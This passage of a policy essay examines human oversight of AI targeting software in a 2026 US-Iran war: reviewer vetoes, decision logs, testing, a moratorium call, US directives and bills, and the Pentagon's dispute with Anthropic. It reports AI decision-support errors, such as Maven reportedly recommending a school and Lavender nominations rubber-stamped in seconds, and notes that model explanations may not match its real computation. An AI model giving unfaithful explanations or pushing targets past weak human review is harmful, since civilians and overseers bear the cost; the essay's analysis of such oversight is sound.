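Taken literally, a veto is weaker than having a human in the loop, because the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects. Sharma contrasts the veto she proposes with symbolic approval, so she clearly wants something stronger than either phrase guarantees. A rule would have to specify that an attack cannot proceed until a reviewer approves it. Otherwise attacks would go ahead by default whenever the reviewers fell behind.

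The reviewer also needs time. The ICRC recommends "tactical patience", which may mean slowing down at certain points so that people can deliberate. A useful test is whether the reviewer has time to get an answer to a question. If a new satellite image takes six hours to arrive and the strike is in two, a reviewer with doubts can only refuse or let the strike proceed. A fixed minimum for every target would be easy to enforce but less useful, because ten minutes may be plenty for a warship at sea and far too little for a building in a city.

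The ICRC says the software should let users challenge its outputs and see how current the underlying data are, without giving them more information than they can absorb. Users must also check its outputs against all other reasonably available intelligence. This check works only if the other sources are independent. Two databases may agree that a building is a barracks because one copied the label from the other.

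Authority means that the reviewer can stop or delay an attack without asking a superior and without harming their own career. A superior could still overrule the decision, but would have to record their name and reason in the log. Zampaglione and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that using AI in value judgements can create an accountability gap, in which legal and moral responsibility no longer coincide. Recording who overruled an objection would narrow that gap.

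A military could test its veto in exercises by adding records with known errors to a target list and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services test screeners in a similar way, by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans. The share of targets that reviewers reject is harder to interpret, because a low figure may mean that the list is good or that nobody is looking closely. Even reviewers who catch 90% of errors will approve one wrong target on average if 10 records in a list of 1,000 are wrong.

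### One outdated record

Target record 4471 is an invented example. An analyst labels a building as a militia supply depot in 2014, and the newest image on file dates from 2015. The building becomes a clinic in 2019, but nobody updates the record.

The military's lawyers approved the targeting software on condition that it show the date of the newest image beside each target. Buchan explains that reviewers can attach such conditions under Article 36. A later update replaces the date with a confidence score, and record 4471 scores highly because the old label matches the old image. If oversight ended with the purchase, nobody would examine the update. Under lifecycle oversight, developers test the update on a set that includes outdated records, notice that these now score well, and call in the lawyers, who insist on restoring the date.

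The review does not correct record 4471, however, because Article 36 reviews cover the normal or expected use of a system and do not check every entry in a database. Sharma's first demand covers training, updates and use, but to prevent this kind of error, oversight would also have to cover how the target data is maintained.

The log shows that nobody has checked the building since 2015. If only investigators read the log, they will learn this after the strike. But a program could also scan it before the strike and put on hold any target whose newest image is more than, say, 90 days old. The reviewer would then see record 4471 with a warning.

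The reviewer asks for a new image and refuses to release the target until it arrives. The new image shows ambulances outside the building, so she rejects the target. Her correction also has to reach the original database, or the building will be on the next target list as a depot again. The analyst's note on the Minab school never reached the original database. If the reviewer had missed the error and the strike had gone ahead, investigators could at least have used the log to find other targets with labels from the same source.

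### Chatham House's proposals

Chatham House published its proposals two days after Sharma wrote hers. It considers a binding international framework unlikely in the short term. It argues that militaries should still develop rules in their own interest, because relying too much on AI can lead them to hit the wrong targets. It suggests that states, armed forces, technology companies, academics and civil society build a shared understanding of how to do this. Sharma, by contrast, wants middle powers to press for binding norms.

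Chatham House's main idea is better human-machine teaming, in which people and software each do what they are better at. For record 4471, software is better at finding every old image in a database, and a person is better at judging what ambulances outside a building mean. Teaming has an advantage over a veto alone because it shapes both jobs from the start instead of adding a person at the end. But Chatham House does not specify who must make the final decision or how much time they need, so a military could describe almost any arrangement as teaming.

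It also recommends considering how to monitor AI malfunctions and improve systems in complex environments. This overlaps with lifecycle oversight, but "malfunction" does not cover record 4471, where the software worked as its designers intended. The ICRC's proposed reviews would catch more problems because they also cover users' behaviour and the effects on civilians. If a review found a problem with reliability, compliance or safety, the military would stop using the system, then modify, re-test and re-review it before using it again.

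### Objections and replies

Militaries have good reasons to keep targeting logs secret. The logs could expose intelligence sources, and details of how a model recognises vehicles could help an enemy deceive it. Buchan gives the example of changing a school bus's appearance so that a system classifies it as military transport. But inspectors with security clearance can audit the logs without making them public. France has also proposed that states exchange information on their review procedures, which need not reveal any targets. Outsiders would still have to trust the inspectors, and Buchan notes that secrecy already makes people doubt whether states review weapons rigorously, or at all.

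A log may also fail to show why a model recommended a target, since developers cannot always explain what a neural network does. A language model can give reasons for a ranking, but these may be plausible without matching the calculation that produced it. An auditor can get better evidence by rerunning the case with one detail changed, using the saved data and the same version of the software. If record 4471 drops off the list when the auditor changes "depot" to "clinic", the label was decisive. If a newer or older image date makes no difference, the system probably did not use the age of its data. The auditor would need to repeat each test, since language models can give different answers to the same question, and the supplier would have to keep old versions available. These tests will not fully explain the model, but investigators can still use an ordinary log to answer many of the questions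 that matter after a wrong strike, such as how old the data were and who checked them.

Rival states would also struggle to verify each other's compliance. Inspectors can count missile launchers by satellite, but a state could show them one version of its software and use another in war. This is a serious problem for a treaty that limits what military AI can do. It matters less for logs and vetoes, because a state that uses them wastes fewer missiles on the wrong buildings and kills fewer civilians, even if its rival has none. The state's duty to verify targets also does not depend on the enemy's conduct.

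The remaining objection is that the three demands cause delays, though not equally. Automatic logging takes almost no time. Legal reviews happen before an update reaches its users, but the delay can do harm if the update fixes a dangerous fault. If the current model confuses ambulances with army trucks, for example, troops should not have to keep using it while lawyers examine the replacement. An emergency procedure could allow the fix at once and require a review within days.

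A veto takes time during the fighting. Cooper said that AI helped US commanders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react", and that speed matters when a mobile launcher is about to fire. But most targets US forces struck in Iran were not dynamic, and waiting a day for a new image of a building will often do little harm. Delay would do more harm in the opening hours of a war, when commanders want to hit many sites before the enemy can respond, though planners can recheck preplanned targets before the war begins.

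## A moratorium on AI-based targeting and limits on speed

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots would accept much longer delays than these. In June 2026 they called on states to immediately stop basing targeting decisions on AI, and to resume only once rules and safeguards exist. Human Rights Watch set out the call in its briefing for that month's UN meeting on military AI. The moratorium concerns AI used for decision support. The briefing does not cover autonomous weapons, for which Human Rights Watch wants a separate treaty.

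### The call and its conditions

The moratorium would cover "any AI system, including generative AI". States would also have to disclose at once what part AI plays in their use of force and how it affects civilians. The moratorium would stay in place until they had met four conditions.

One requirement is that targeting systems not use data that are unreliable, otherwise unsuitable, or gathered in violation of human rights. This could rule out a lawful satellite photo that is too old to rely on, or accurate phone records that came from mass surveillance. *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) criticizes delegations at the June meeting for treating such records as neutral technical inputs, although collecting them requires a legal basis.

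States would also have to ensure meaningful human control, including over speed and scale. Human Rights Watch takes this to mean that neither may exceed the users' cognitive capacities. An "approve" button would not be enough if targets arrived faster than users could consider them.

A related condition is that life-and-death decisions must not become automated in practice. An officer with plenty of time could still violate this condition by approving every target without reading the file. The Stop Killer Robots Youth Network (2026) told the June meeting that automation bias and time pressure undermine accountable decisions even where human oversight nominally exists.

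Finally, every system would have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Traceability mostly requires keeping decision logs. Explainability is much harder to achieve for large neural networks, and that requirement alone could keep the moratorium in force for years.

Human Rights Watch does not specify how reliable a system must be, or who would decide that a state had met the conditions. If each state decided for itself, the United States could say it already complies, since its commander in the region insists that people make the final decisions. If all states had to agree, a single objector could make the moratorium permanent.

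Other groups made similar demands that differed in scope. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026), written for Article 36, a campaign group named after the rule on weapons reviews, called on 27 March for a halt to such targeting. It also called for people to have the right to keep their personal data out of targeting systems. In June, Privacy International (2026) called for a moratorium on AI "for the use of force", such as decision support.

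Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare* of 15 June goes furthest. Its signatories are 137 organisations and 165 individuals, including dozens of Google employees. They want companies to stop supplying AI for targeting, and to stop selling language models for other military decisions until real accountability and human control are possible. They argue that neither a human in the loop nor built-in guardrails can currently make AI targeting acceptable. Stop Killer Robots also signed this statement, but Human Rights Watch did not. The two positions are compatible, because a state could accept the four conditions and conclude that no existing system meets them.

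### Time pressure that the attacker creates

Human Rights Watch bases its argument about speed on the existing duty to take precautions in attack. The argument can be set out in five steps.

1. Attackers must take all feasible precautions, including checks on the target.
2. Precautions are feasible if they are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. This definition comes from the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines.
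3. The time available is one of those circumstances. An officer with two minutes cannot wait for a new satellite image, so the law expects less of her than of an officer with two days.
4. Sometimes the attacker has caused the shortage of time, by choosing an AI-enabled method that produces targets faster than its staff can check them.
5. If that shortage counted as an excuse, attackers could reduce their legal duties simply by speeding up. An attacker therefore cannot plead time pressure that it created.

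A government would contest the conclusion. Additional Protocol I does not mention self-imposed time pressure, and Human Rights Watch cites an academic article for the point, not a court judgment. A government could reply that the definition covers all circumstances, whoever caused them.

Other areas of international law offer some support. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the emergency. The comparison is imperfect, because necessity excuses a state that has broken a rule, whereas feasibility determines whether it broke the rule at all.

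A safer argument starts from the attacker's choice of means and methods of warfare, which the duty to take precautions also covers, as Human Rights Watch notes. Commanders largely settle the pace of a campaign during planning, when they may have months. A court could therefore ask whether a slower plan was feasible then, without having to decide whether an officer with 40 seconds did all she could.

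The United States might answer that a slower opening would have let Iran disperse its launchers and hide its commanders. That is a legitimate military concern, and it may justify hurrying an attack on a launcher. It is a much weaker reason for not checking a building that had stood in the same place for years, although people and equipment can leave a building too. Each target has to be judged separately, by what the attacker would have lost by waiting and whether the enemy or the attacker's own schedule set the deadline.

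Some armed forces are deliberately shortening the targeting cycle. Britain tested a prototype, Project ASGARD, at a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, about four months after awarding the contract. According to Human Rights Watch, its promoters said it could cut the cycle from hours or days to minutes and so help double the army's lethality. An army that advertises this gain in advance will find it hard to argue that the resulting time pressure was imposed on it.

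Human Rights Watch does not propose a maximum number of targets per day. One way to write such a limit would be to tie it to staffing:

Maximum targets per day = (reviewers × hours each works) ÷ (hours per check × checks per target)

If a rule required two people to check each target for half an hour, 20 reviewers working 12 hours each could approve at most 240 targets a day. A force that wanted to strike 1,000 a day would need 84 reviewers. A military could still use faster software, but not as a reason to cut the number of people who check its output. The half hour would have to be an average, so that a commander could allow more time for difficult targets, and the rule would need a separate procedure for an enemy launcher that is about to fire.

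### What testing would have to show

Human Rights Watch also argues that militaries are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that they are now testing it in combat. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does the job its users need. A model could meet its specification by matching buildings to their labels 99% of the time and still be useless for targeting if the labels are ten years old.

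The legal reason for testing is that attackers must be able to foresee the effects of what they use. Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks by means whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Human Rights Watch argues that using an unpredictable system against people or objects breaks the rules even if no civilian is hurt. This argument works best for weapons. A decision-support system's ranked list affects nobody until a person acts on it, so tests of these systems have to cover the software and its users together. The ICRC likewise wants tests to include how users interact with a system and whether they rely on it too much.

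Showing accuracy alone takes a lot of evidence. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 test sites, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that its true error rate is below about 1%. At 1,000 targets a day, that could still mean ten wrong targets daily. To show an error rate below one in 1,000, the model would have to classify about 3,000 sites without a mistake, and to show that rate for schools in particular, all of those sites would have to be schools.

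Even these figures hold only if the test sites resemble those in the war. The ICRC says that tests should simulate enemy deception and realistic civilian activity. It also warns that training data can quickly lose their value once fighting begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. Human Rights Watch points out that data from one war may also be unsuitable for another. Ukraine opened its battlefield data to its allies' AI models in March 2026, but learning to recognise Russian armour in open fields does not teach a model to recognise a clinic in an Iranian port.

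Testing each tool separately can also miss problems that arise when the tools are used together. If four tools work in sequence and each is right 98% of the time, about 8% of the final outputs will contain at least one error, assuming the errors are independent. The ICRC warns that errors can cascade in this way across a planning process.

To test human review, a military could repeat the exercise with planted errors at a wartime pace, giving the software to only one of two groups of trained reviewers. Comparing the groups would show whether the software helps people reject wrong targets. That is what matters for the moratorium's conditions, and even a high accuracy score for the model does not measure it.

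No programme of this kind would prove a system safe. Formal proofs are hard to apply to systems that work with probabilities, so engineers rely on simulations and trials, which provide only partial evidence. The ICRC therefore wants developers to record the limits of their tests and tell users about them, including when they have tested a system only in simulation. Human Rights Watch is stricter. It accepts that developers will improve systems step by step but objects to their doing so on the battlefield, and it considers withdrawing a faulty system afterwards an insufficient safeguard.

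### What counts as a basis for a decision

The scope of the moratorium depends on the phrase "basis for", which Human Rights Watch does not define. Three uses of AI show why this leaves the scope unclear.

In the mildest case, a language model condenses 40 intelligence reports about a building into one paragraph without proposing an attack. But if it leaves out the one report that mentions children, and the officer reads only the paragraph, the omission may determine whether the building is attacked. A moratorium on all such summaries would stop much of what intelligence staff now use language models for, while one that exempted them all would not prevent this mistake.

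AI can also rank targets that people have put on a list. The order affects how much checking each target gets, even if the military intends to strike all of them eventually. The Minab school was on such a list, and Maven reportedly recommended it for the hurried first day.

Nomination is the clearest case, because the software adds people or places that nobody had listed. Human Rights Watch cites +972 Magazine on Israel's Lavender system, which reportedly nominated tens of thousands of people in Gaza. Intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each, a pace at which one person could approve about 180 names an hour. They often checked only that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in some cases. One officer said he added nothing beyond a stamp of approval.

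The table applies four wordings to these cases and asks whether each would rule the use out.

| Wording | Summarising reports | Ranking targets | Nominating targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch: no AI as "the basis for targeting decisions" | Only if the officer relies on the summary | Probably | Yes |
| Guyot and Moyes: no AI as "a basis for target recommendations" | Probably not | Yes, if the ranking recommends what to strike | Yes |
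| Access Now: no AI tools "in the conduct of military targeting" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ICRC: AI never the "sole basis" for a legal assessment | Only without other sources | Only without other sources | Only without other sources |

Guyot and Moyes come closest to wording that a lawyer could apply, because they describe what the software does, which is process data to generate, identify or recommend targets. But they also say that future rules should stop AI from being the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions. That is harder to apply, because an inspector cannot observe an officer's reasoning, and any officer can claim that the software's recommendation was only one factor.

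None of these wordings would have corrected the Minab record. Even without Maven, US planners could have attacked the school using the old list. A moratorium might have helped indirectly, if planning by hand had forced US forces to strike fewer sites on the first day and reviewers had used the extra time to check each one.

### What the Red Cross and UN officials asked for

The recommendations of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) do not include a moratorium on AI decision support. Its April 2025 submission says that armed forces should first ask whether to use such a tool at all for a given task. The ICRC would exclude AI from nuclear command and control, and would not let it generate target profiles or recommendations that feed directly into weapons designed to attack people autonomously. For other purposes, forces should use a system only for tasks and in settings for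 which they have tested and reviewed it, and should train users to recognise the system's weaknesses and their own. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* page lists decision support, autonomous weapons and cyber operations as three military uses of AI that pose significant risks.

The war does not seem to have changed this position much, but the organisation has become more insistent about speed. In October 2026, the ICRC's Laurent Gisel told 404 Media that software creates targets faster and forces then attack them faster, which raises "great concerns" about human control. He noted that people trust machines more when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry, as soldiers often are. Gault (2026) reports in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* that one of Gisel's red lines is decision support that removes the human from the process, and that he wants specific limits and restrictions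 on it. This is narrower than Human Rights Watch's call, since most militaries would say that their software does not remove the human. In March, Geairon had argued on the ICRC's law blog that protecting civilian infrastructure depends less on how well the technology performs than on legal discipline, transparency and human judgment.

UN human rights officials asked for less than the campaigners did. In early March, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, drew attention to reports that AI was being used in targeting. He said there must always be meaningful human control over the use of weapons, according to Nation Thailand's *UN rights chief warns Middle East war is eroding international law* (2026). He did not say what such control would require of software like Maven.

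Later that month, Türk asked the United States to finish its investigation of the Minab strike as soon as possible and publish the findings. OHCHR's summary of the *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* does not mention AI. Global Issues' *AI* (2026) reports that in September he backed an urgent ban on "weapons that can take lives without human involvement". That ban would not cover Maven, because people order the strikes.

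Staff from his office took part in side events at the June meeting, where speakers stressed that human rights law applies throughout an AI system's life. Joris and colleagues regret that the official sessions gave this point little attention. They point to a 2024 General Assembly resolution that called on states not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. The resolution comes close to the kind of conditional halt campaigners want, but it covers only non-military AI.

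### The case against a moratorium

The proposal is arguably too broad. Human Rights Watch itself describes AI as a set of different, interconnected systems whose uses call for different policies, which is hard to reconcile with a halt to "any AI system". Some of these systems protect civilians. Several armed forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties before an attack. The ICRC thinks AI could also help planners search public sources for information about civilians in cities, choose less destructive weapons, and recognise the emblems that mark hospitals.

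The moratorium could allow these tools, because a warning that a building is a hospital is not a basis for attacking it. Drafters could explicitly exempt software that can only remove a target from a list or put it on hold. But users may then treat the lack of a warning as permission, much as some of Central Command's staff reportedly did with Maven. The exemption would therefore need a rule that the lack of a warning does not count as verification.

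Governments are more likely to object that the enemy would not observe the moratorium. States want responsible limits on military AI that a less scrupulous opponent cannot exploit, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. The concern is most serious for defence against incoming missiles, where a delay of seconds matters. Human Rights Watch describes competition as a cause of hasty adoption, but does not explain how a state that respected the moratorium should fight one that ignored it. An exemption for missile defence would partly answer the objection, but would lead to arguments over which attacks are defensive.

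The countries whose participation in a moratorium matters most are the least likely to join. At the June meeting, participants discussed measures as strong as a binding ban on AI in targeting. According to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), Russia rejected anything binding and the United States did not attend. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) also notes that the great powers are reluctant to make rules together. A moratorium joined only by states with little military AI would barely restrict them and would protect few civilians in the near term, though it could set a standard for later.

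Checking compliance would be very difficult, because the same computer can run logistics software and rank targets. Public disclosure would help with states that want to be believed. The US Defense Department has already released figures showing that the use of Maven surged during the Iran war, so secrecy does not rule out all reporting. The Access Now statement instead addresses suppliers, which are far fewer than military units. Its signatories concede that companies may have little control over their products after signing a military contract, so they want companies to refuse such contracts. Neither approach would expose a government that built its own software and kept it secret.

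The most serious moral objection to a moratorium is that AI could make attacks more precise, in which case a pause would lead to more deaths. Guyot and Moyes reply that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm civilians have actually suffered, and that the pattern so far is more attacks with very little human evaluation. In *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight*, a statement to the UN Security Council, the ICRC's chief legal officer recalled that promoters had once presented chemical weapons as more benign than artillery, and blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets. These examples justify asking for evidence, but they do not show that the claims about AI are false. Guided bombs did turn out to be less harmful, at least compared with unguided bombs dropped on the same target.

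Precision also has to be weighed against the volume of strikes. Suppose software cuts the share of wrong targets from 2% to 1% but lets a force strike 1,000 targets a day instead of 100. Wrong strikes then rise from two a day to ten. The total number of mistakes still halves if the force only finishes a fixed list sooner, but it may grow if the force keeps adding targets, as US planners reportedly did before the Iran war.

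## Responses of the United States, China and other governments

A moratorium would have constrained the United States more than most countries, because its forces already used AI extensively. The US government instead sped up adoption. During the war it moved to make Maven a long-term programme, and in June it ordered agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly obstruct its AI policy. Congressional committees approved tighter rules, but these had not become law by late October. In March, China warned against unrestricted military AI, though its own armed forces are pursuing similar technology.

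### Faster adoption at the Pentagon

The US policy predates the war. The Defense Department issued three memoranda on AI and data on 9 January 2026, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth followed them with a speech on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). One memorandum set out the AI Acceleration Strategy. Its seven "Pace-Setting Projects" include AI-powered swarms, software agents for battle management and faster conversion of intelligence into weapons, according to the Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*.

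The strategy also requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use", as Defense One (2026) reports. Its section on responsible AI, subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", rules out models whose "ideological 'tuning'" gets in the way of truthful answers. The department's 2020 ethical principles, by contrast, call for AI that staff can understand, audit and switch off.

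On 9 March, the tenth day of the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed the department to make Maven a "program of record", giving it a formal place in the defence budget. He wrote in a memo obtained by DefenseScoop (2026) that this would provide "stable funding and resourcing". Every regional command already used Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Feinberg wanted the change finished by the end of the fiscal year in September, a timeline that DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes as ambitious.

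The memo also promises rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability for Maven's performance, and puts the Army in charge of all Maven contracts, according to Bloomberg (2026). These measures are the closest the Pentagon came to the lifecycle oversight that Sharma proposed. Congress can follow a formal programme more easily than separate contracts. But tests of the software alone would miss outdated target records and users' misplaced trust in the software.

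The Pentagon has reportedly revised its targeting doctrine. The account is second-hand and comes from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, which in June summarised a Western news report based on an internal document. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs said the revision followed years of study. The new doctrine reportedly keeps the current rule that people initiate actions, but envisages a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. Under such systems, the human reviewer would decide whether to interrupt an action instead of whether to start it.

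Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2 December 2026).

### Directive 3000.09 and the gap around Maven

The main US policy on human judgment is the Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no formal definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the United States said in 2016 that it had left the phrase vague on purpose because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

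*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a NOTUS article, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This overstates the rule, because the directive sets conditions for approving autonomous weapons, which by definition need no operator once activated. War on the Rocks notes that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon.

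In the United States, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The military has to test the weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, and relevant staff must be able to audit the data sources. A new version with substantially different algorithms, targets or operating environments needs a new senior review. Much of what Sharma wants for targeting software is therefore already US policy for autonomous weapons.

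However, the directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems", which appears to leave out Maven. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review. These weapons engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. If Maven recommended a building as a target, an officer approved it and a semi-autonomous missile hit it, neither the software nor the missile would have needed the senior review, although together they would have carried out most of the targeting cycle.

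Just Security describes a related problem with the term "specific target group". In its example, a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a tank formation that it spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may search the area for individual tanks from that formation. If it may, the attack would be based on a human judgment about a situation that no longer exists.

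The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to revise the directive and requires annual reviews after that. The revision must follow a policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also of using reliable and controllable AI. In mid-August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still listed the 2023 version. No revised text appears to have been published by early December. Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so some of the new policy may remain secret.

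Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the study that tested 9,000 people for automation bias, worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official. He told NOTUS that he is not very concerned about a revision, because he trusts the military to want weapons that work reliably. That incentive is weaker for a targeting database, because a strike based on wrong data can look like a success.

### Letters and bills in Congress

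Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump's order. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He also asked which staff the Pentagon had assigned to prevent civilian harm from both kinds of system. There had already been cuts to the teams responsible for this work.

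Gallego based much of his argument on US interests. He warned that if a hastily fielded system killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to US forces, and that an enemy might manipulate the system to bring this about. This argument may persuade senators who would not support a humanitarian treaty. Gallego wanted answers by 26 June, but Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS spoke to Gallego about a week after he sent the letter.

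The most detailed proposals are in the annual US defence policy bill for 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. The draft would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" by law and let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Most of the text follows a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

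| Text | Main requirements | Does it reach Maven? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Testing, senior review and human judgment for weapons | Apparently not | In force since 2023, update ordered in June |
| Trump's June memorandum | Reliable and controllable AI that suppliers cannot block | Yes, but it has no specific rule on targeting | In force |
| Senate defence bill | Human judgment in AI-assisted attack planning, records of target selection, an incident database | Apparently yes | Approved in committee in June |
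| House defence bill | An updated Pentagon directive that considers many of the same issues | Mostly up to the Pentagon | Approved in committee in June |

NOTUS reports that the Senate bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, so the bill seems to cover more than weapons. Liang adds that systems would have to let people supervise and stop them, and to keep records of "target selection data and logic". Those records would resemble Sharma's decision logs. The bill would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If a reviewer noticed before a strike that a supposed barracks was a school, the military could use the database entry to look for other errors from the same source.

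The bill describes what a system must make possible but does not specify how long an officer must spend on a target or what the officer must check. A commander who approved a hundred targets in an hour could still argue that this was appropriate. The bill also relies on the Pentagon's testing office to establish that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

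The bill also encourages military AI, urging the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies and supporting wider use of AI agents. It would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Another section, by Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, orders a study of whether using AI erodes essential military skills. Such erosion could weaken human review, because an officer who never analyses satellite images without software may lose the ability to notice the software's mistakes.

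Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin introduced bills of their own. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a policy can be out of date six months after it is adopted, and that Congress has to consider what adversaries are doing. His point about outdated policy is a reason not to write technical details into law, but a duty to keep records would probably remain useful.

On 22 October, the Center for American Progress urged Congress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to include strong safeguards in the defence bill, which was still unfinished. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

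### The Anthropic dispute

Without a law on AI targeting, a supplier's contract is one of the few other ways to limit it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested how well contractual limits hold. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

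On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days before the war began. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed "a significant supply chain risk" in the department's systems. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by early September.

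Meanwhile, US forces were using Claude through Maven in Iran. This did not obviously break Anthropic's terms, since a model that helps staff rank targets for a person to approve is neither an autonomous weapon nor a tool for watching Americans. So the two limits would not have kept Claude out of the planning for the first day's strikes, even if the Pentagon had accepted them.

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. Sharma writes in Outlook India that critics found its safeguards vague, and that after a public backlash the company amended them to resemble Anthropic's. Public pressure can therefore have some effect on a supplier, but that effect depends on customers' attention and the company's willingness to lose business.

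In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation of Anthropic, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, holding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law. According to the firm, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

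The rulings concern separate designations and different laws, so the California decision did not automatically cancel the one in Washington. As long as the Washington ruling stands, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had skipped the legally required notice and chance to respond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

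The government has a serious argument that a commander cannot depend on software its supplier might switch off or alter during a war, and that voters can remove a government but not a company's directors. This argument is strongest against secret or sudden changes to a model. It is weaker against a restriction written into a contract, because the military knows about it in advance and can buy something else for the prohibited use.

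The White House memorandum extends the Pentagon's position to the other national security agencies. They must ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that US personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. Access Now's signatories want suppliers to refuse targeting work, but Anthropic was punished for refusing much less. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that other US firms could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

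### Why Washington opposes a global regime

The US objection to international rules also predates the war. In November 2025, the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. Its delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

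The resolution itself would not have created such a regime. It urged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and authorised a three-day meeting, which was held in June 2026 without the United States. The objection is therefore to what such talks might lead to. Klare connects the objection with Trump's aim of winning a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence", and with technology executives' claims that even mild international controls threaten their work.

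Distrust of rivals probably also shapes the US position. In the June memorandum, Trump accused US competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". If he is right, a treaty could restrain the United States more than its rivals. That risk is a reason to demand strong verification, but it hardly justifies avoiding discussion of logs, which would help US forces whatever their rivals did.

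### China's warning and its own plans

China's Defence Ministry criticised the "unrestricted application of AI by the military" in March, as quoted in Outlook India. It warned of "technological runaway" and said that "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" would weaken ethical restraints and accountability in war.

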